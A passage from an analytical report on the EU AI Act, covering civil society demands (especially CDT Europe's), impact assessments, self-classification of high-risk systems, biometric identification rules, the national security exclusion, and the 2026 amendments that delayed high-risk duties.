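Lawrence-Archer also gave the example of a program that schedules job interviews. It would count as high-risk under the draft AI Act because it serves recruitment, but would hardly trigger a data protection assessment. The example shows that the two tests differ, but it also supports companies' complaint that Parliament would make them assess trivial uses. On cost, Avaaz replied that lawmakers could limit the duty to the riskiest uses, such as medicine, policing and borders. It also polled 800 people in small and medium-sized Spanish businesses and found that 85% favoured the requirement, though this is not evidence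 of what an assessment would cost.

The opinion shows that data protection assessments leave gaps, but how many the new assessment would fill depended on the final wording. On 13 December 2023, Pandit (2023), an academic at Dublin City University, compared a post-deal version of the duty with the GDPR's requirements. In what Pandit called a "rudimentary analysis", the only differences were AI-specific concepts and the human oversight requirement. According to *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a study by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, the adopted duty binds only certain deployers, mainly public bodies, and has few procedural requirements.

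### Proof that a system is not high-risk

Since the assessment applied only to high-risk systems, companies had a reason to avoid that label. The Commission's draft automatically classified a system as high-risk if it was for a listed use, such as selecting job applicants. The Council's text made an exception for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, while Parliament's let providers judge whether their own systems posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk had to notify the authority, which could object and could penalise a wrong classification. In July, Ceraulo and Reis reported that some governments were interested in Parliament's approach but wanted to drop the notification requirement.

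After the December deal, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned in *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* that developers would have "a wide margin of discretion" to decide that their systems were not high-risk. CDT Europe shared this concern. In its bulletin that month, it argued that a provider who denies its system is high-risk should submit a fundamental rights impact assessment as proof, according to *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, a round-up of reactions published by the European AI & Society Fund, one of CDT Europe's funders. The Fund attributed the proposal to CDT Europe and did not mention McGowan.

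Suppose a firm sells a program for sorting job applications and says it only ranks them for a human recruiter. If the firm may classify its own product, it only has to give its reasons. Under CDT Europe's proposal, it would also have to show how the ranking affects people such as women returning from a career break, whose applications the recruiter may never reach. The authority would then have specific evidence to check, and the firm could no longer avoid this work by denying the risk.

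But the proposal would give the task to providers, who know less than deployers about each use and would have to write more generally about the uses they could foresee. Makers of harmless tools, such as the interview scheduler, would also have to do a full assessment to show that they did not need one. A full assessment seems reasonable for police software, but a shorter form would probably do for a scheduler.

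Providers may also carry out assessments badly. FRA (2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many people working with high-risk systems did not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. FRA concluded that self-assessments work only with independent oversight from well-resourced bodies. A provider could therefore escape the high-risk duties by submitting a poor assessment as proof, unless the authority had staff who could recognise it as poor.

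## Joint civil society statements and what the law adopted

CDT Europe was willing to let the police search for an individual suspect's face once safeguards were in place. The largest coalitions of rights groups opposed this, and CDT Europe's name does not appear on their joint statements. It signed a later letter on the rule of law, which did not ask for a ban on face recognition.

### The coalitions' demands

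In November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Amnesty International and 113 other organisations published a joint list of proposed changes. (Statewatch, a civil liberties group that signed, counted 115.) They wanted the ban on remote biometric identification in public places to cover companies as well as the police, and recordings as well as live video, with no exceptions. They also wanted bans on emotion recognition, on software that predicts crime, and on profiling migrants in ways that restrict the right to seek asylum.

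The groups' other main complaint was that the draft put nearly all the duties on providers. Its public database would list products but not who used them. A benefit claimant could have learned that a fraud-detection program existed, but not that the local council was using it. The groups asked that deployers assess the effect on people's rights before using any high-risk system, and enter each use in the database with the assessment's results. The Commission expected each country to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff for supervision, which the groups called "clearly insufficient".

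According to Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023), the next big statement came on 12 July 2023 and had 150 signatories. Amnesty International was one of its 13 drafters. Parliament had adopted its position a month earlier, so the groups could defend much of that text against the Council. They went further than Parliament on recorded footage, accepting no exception even for serious crimes. They also opposed both institutions on Article 6, because both had given developers some say in whether their own systems were high-risk.

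Amnesty International published the statement on police, borders and security that September as *EU policymakers* (2023). It has 115 signatories, some of them individual academics, and its annex goes through the draft article by article. The signatories wanted border areas and the surroundings of migrant detention centres to count as public places. They also wanted the high-risk list to include border drones, thermal cameras and hand-held fingerprint scanners, and they wanted a ban on exporting any system that was illegal in the EU.

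### What CDT Europe signed

CDT Europe is not on any of these three lists, but it is listed as a signatory of *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law* (2023), which Amnesty International also published. More than 60 organisations backed this letter, which European Civic Forum's *JOINT LETTER* (2023) dates to 28 September. The signatories asked for impact assessments for all high-risk systems, no exclusion for national security, and a return to the Commission's version of Article 6.

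On 7 September, 118 groups called for the Commission's version of Article 6 in BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). CDT Europe does not appear among the signatories in Amnesty International's copy of the statement, but it supported the same demand three weeks later, so disagreement is an unlikely reason for its absence. It may have missed the deadline, or nobody may have asked it to sign. The same could be true of the other statements it did not sign, although its published demands would also fit with an unwillingness to support a total ban on remote identification.

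Signing a joint statement is better evidence of an organisation's position than not signing, but it shows only roughly the least the organisation wanted. A note at the end of the 2021 statement calls the text a "baseline agreement" and adds that some signatories' own positions go further. CDT Europe's signature on the rule of law letter also suggests that its December 2023 proposal was a fallback. In December it proposed using an impact assessment as proof that a system is not high-risk, but in September it had asked for the loophole to be removed altogether.

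Wisniak (2021) set out the views of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) in *Position Statement on the EU AI Act* and thanked six people, including McGowan, for "invaluable feedback on very short notice". ECNL wanted a ban on automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in public places "in any context". It rejected even the exception for missing children, because no public evidence showed that face recognition helped to find them. It also wanted users of AI systems to assess the effect on human rights before and during use.

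The acknowledgement shows that McGowan was commenting on other groups' AI Act papers by July 2021, three months after the Act was proposed. It does not show what she said, whether ECNL took her advice, or whether she agreed with the result. The ban ECNL called for was wider than anything CDT Europe asked for in 2023, so attributing it to her would be risky.

### The adopted text

The table compares the coalitions' demands with the law.

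| Issue | Demand | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification (Article 5) | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban on police use in public places, with exceptions for certain victims and missing people, threats to life, terrorist attacks, and suspects of listed crimes |
| Later identification (Article 26) | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Legal but high-risk; police searches for a suspect usually need approval |
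| Impact assessments (Article 27) | Every deployer of a high-risk system, with publication and the involvement of affected people | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit scoring or life and health insurance systems |
| Self-assessment of high risk (Article 6) | Return to automatic classification | Providers may exempt systems that do only minor tasks, but never systems that profile people |
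| Registration (Article 49) | Police and migration authorities register publicly, like others | They register in a non-public section |
| National security (Article 2) | No blanket exclusion | Systems used exclusively for national security are outside the law |

The groups did best on subjects that had little to do with policing. The law kept the impact assessment in a narrower form, and most public authorities must publish a summary of their assessments in the public database. People can complain to a supervisory authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions. Emotion recognition is illegal at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but police and border authorities may still use it. The ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. The law does not include an export ban.

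Article 6 is stricter than the Council's exception for "purely accessory" output. A provider can claim an exemption only for work such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human decision. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system before selling it. Unlike in Parliament's version, it does not have to notify an authority and give it time to object. An authority that notices a problem later can overrule the provider, and can fine it for misclassifying a system to escape the rules.

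The non-public register is also less complete than the public one. Under Article 49, only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the entries on police, migration and border systems. Providers leave out the description of the data a system uses and how it works, and police forces do not have to enter a summary of their impact assessment. CDT Europe objected to the Council's text on the grounds that misidentified people may never learn of the software, and that objection therefore still applies.

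### The national security exclusion

The Commission's draft excluded only systems for military use. The Council added defence and national security, and negotiators kept both additions in the final Article 2 despite the protests of 2023. The exclusion covers systems sold or used "exclusively" for these purposes, whatever kind of organisation carries out the work, so a private contractor that runs face recognition for an intelligence service is also exempt.

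Governments relied on the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". On this view, the exclusion takes no power from the EU because the member states never gave it that power. The Act's preamble also cites security services' particular operational needs and the national rules that already apply to them. For example, an agency watching a suspected foreign spy could hardly describe its software in a register or consult the people it might affect.

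CDT Europe and the other signatories of the rule of law letter replied that there is no commonly accepted definition of national security. A government could therefore apply the label to surveillance of its critics, and the danger would be greatest where courts are weak. The signatories accepted that security can justify limits on rights but wanted each exception judged case by case. As an example of misuse, they cited Pegasus, spyware that some member states used against journalists, civil society and opposition politicians. Its use is good evidence that governments misuse the label, but does not show that the AI Act would have helped, since spyware for breaking into phones is not necessarily an AI system.

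The treaty argument is weaker for commercial software than for software a state writes itself. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French and Belgian rules that made telecoms companies store customers' data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not in itself put a measure outside EU law. The court applied EU law because the duty fell on private companies, and said that different rules apply where the state acts directly. The exclusion covers both kinds of software, but by analogy with this case, the EU could probably have set standards for a company that sells face recognition to an intelligence agency. It would have had much less power over a program that the agency writes and runs itself.

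The word "exclusively" limits the security exemption. According to the preamble, a system with both security and policing purposes must comply with the Act, and so must a security system that the police later use against ordinary crime. But an authority that does not supervise a system while it is exempt may never learn that its use has changed.

Terrorism is the hardest case because it is both a crime and a threat to national security. Police who want to scan a crowd for a terrorist suspect need approval under Article 5, but an intelligence agency that does the same exclusively for national security needs none under the Act. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still bind the agency. People can rely on them to challenge surveillance in court, but this is difficult for someone who does not know they were watched.

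### A burglary suspect on camera

Suppose a doorbell camera films a man breaking into a house, and the police want to search for him live through the cameras at the main railway station. Article 5 forbids this, because it allows live searches for a suspect only if the offence is on a list of serious crimes in an annex and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Burglary is not on the list, even though breaking into someone's home can bring ten years in prison in Germany. Under the Council's 2022 text, the length of the sentence could have been enough to allow the search.

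Armed robbery is on the list. To look for an armed robber, the police would need a national law that allows live searches, an impact assessment, and approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they could start at once and ask for approval within 24 hours.

Recorded footage is much easier to use. A detective may compare the burglar's face from the doorbell video with the police's photo database without approval. Article 26 requires none for the first identification of a possible suspect if it rests on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, as it would here. If the software suggests a name and the detective wants to trace this man through three weeks of recordings from the station, that is a targeted search for a suspect. The detective must then get approval from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. If approval is refused, the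 police must stop the search and delete the data.

Article 26 would allow the same search for a minor offence such as shoplifting. CDT Europe had wanted every search to need a court order and to be limited to a list of serious crimes. It did get its condition that the police may not arrest anyone based on a match alone. Under the Act, two people should also check a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but countries can exempt the police by law if they consider the check disproportionate.

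Article 26 also forbids searching recordings in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, the threat of one, or a missing person. This should stop the police from identifying everyone at a peaceful demonstration the next day. But if someone broke a window during the march, the police might argue that the link exists, and the article does not specify how many faces they could then check.

### An employer and a bank

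A private furniture company that uses a program to rank job applications does not have to do an impact assessment under Article 27. It is neither a public body nor a provider of public services, and the only other private uses the article covers are credit and insurance. The program is still high-risk because it is for recruitment, and its provider cannot claim an exemption because ranking applicants means profiling them. The company must therefore tell applicants and its workers' representatives about the system, have a competent person oversee it, and probably do a data protection assessment under the GDPR.

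A private hospital that ranks nurses with the same program would probably have to do the assessment, because the preamble gives healthcare as an example of a public service. The nurses may face the same risk as the furniture company's applicants. Whether the article applies therefore depends partly on who deploys the system, while the coalitions wanted it to cover every deployer of a high-risk system.

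A bank must carry out an assessment if it uses AI to decide whether individuals can repay a loan. It has to describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. It must then send the results to the supervisory authority, but it does not have to consult borrowers or publish the assessment. The duty does not cover software for detecting fraud or scoring companies. It also does not seem to cover the bank's recruitment software, since that has nothing to do with credit.

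### The 2026 amendments

None of the duties in the bank's case apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026), and the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records final adoption on 29 June. The EU's Official Journal published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

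The rules for high-risk uses such as policing, hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The ban on live identification has applied since February 2025 and did not change. The EU also added a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and this ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

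In the burglary case, the police are already subject to the limits on live searches but not yet to those on recordings, which data protection law for the police covers in the meantime. Software that was on the market before December 2027 gets more time. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring it into line, and private deployers have no deadline. The bank may never have to assess its credit program if the program's design does not change significantly. Copies sold after 2027 get the same treatment if the provider sold the first one before December 2027. The original Act already treated older systems more leniently, but the amendments postponed the cut-off date by 16 months.

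In July 2025, the year after McGowan left, CDT Europe was one of more than 50 organisations that warned the Commission against the delay, according to Euronews' *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (2025). It also signed a letter against the Commission's plan to stop registering systems that providers consider exempt, according to CADE Project's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, from April 2026, CDT Europe complained about the slow creation of the Advisory Forum, the body through which outside groups are supposed to advise on the Act.

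The groups lost on the delay but won most of what they wanted on registration. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported that negotiators had restored the duty to register. However, the final law no longer requires the public entry to include the provider's summary of its reasons or the countries where the system is available. A journalist will be able to see from the entry that a company calls its recruitment tool a "narrow procedural task", but not why. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning.

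The changes to impact assessments are smaller. Deployers may refer to parts of their data protection assessment instead of writing them again, and the Commission's AI Office must provide a questionnaire, including through an automated tool, which should save work. But a questionnaire will not supply the know-how that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency found lacking in 2025. If deployers copy a data protection assessment that did not cover discrimination, the impact assessment will have the same gap.

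In July 2025, by contrast, the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause because they found the rules unclear and overlapping. They had a good case on timing. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, those bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

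The amendments did not satisfy those who want weaker duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that several groups in Parliament also wanted more simplification, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Companies' estimates of the burden are still forecasts, because no company has to meet the high-risk duties before December 2027.
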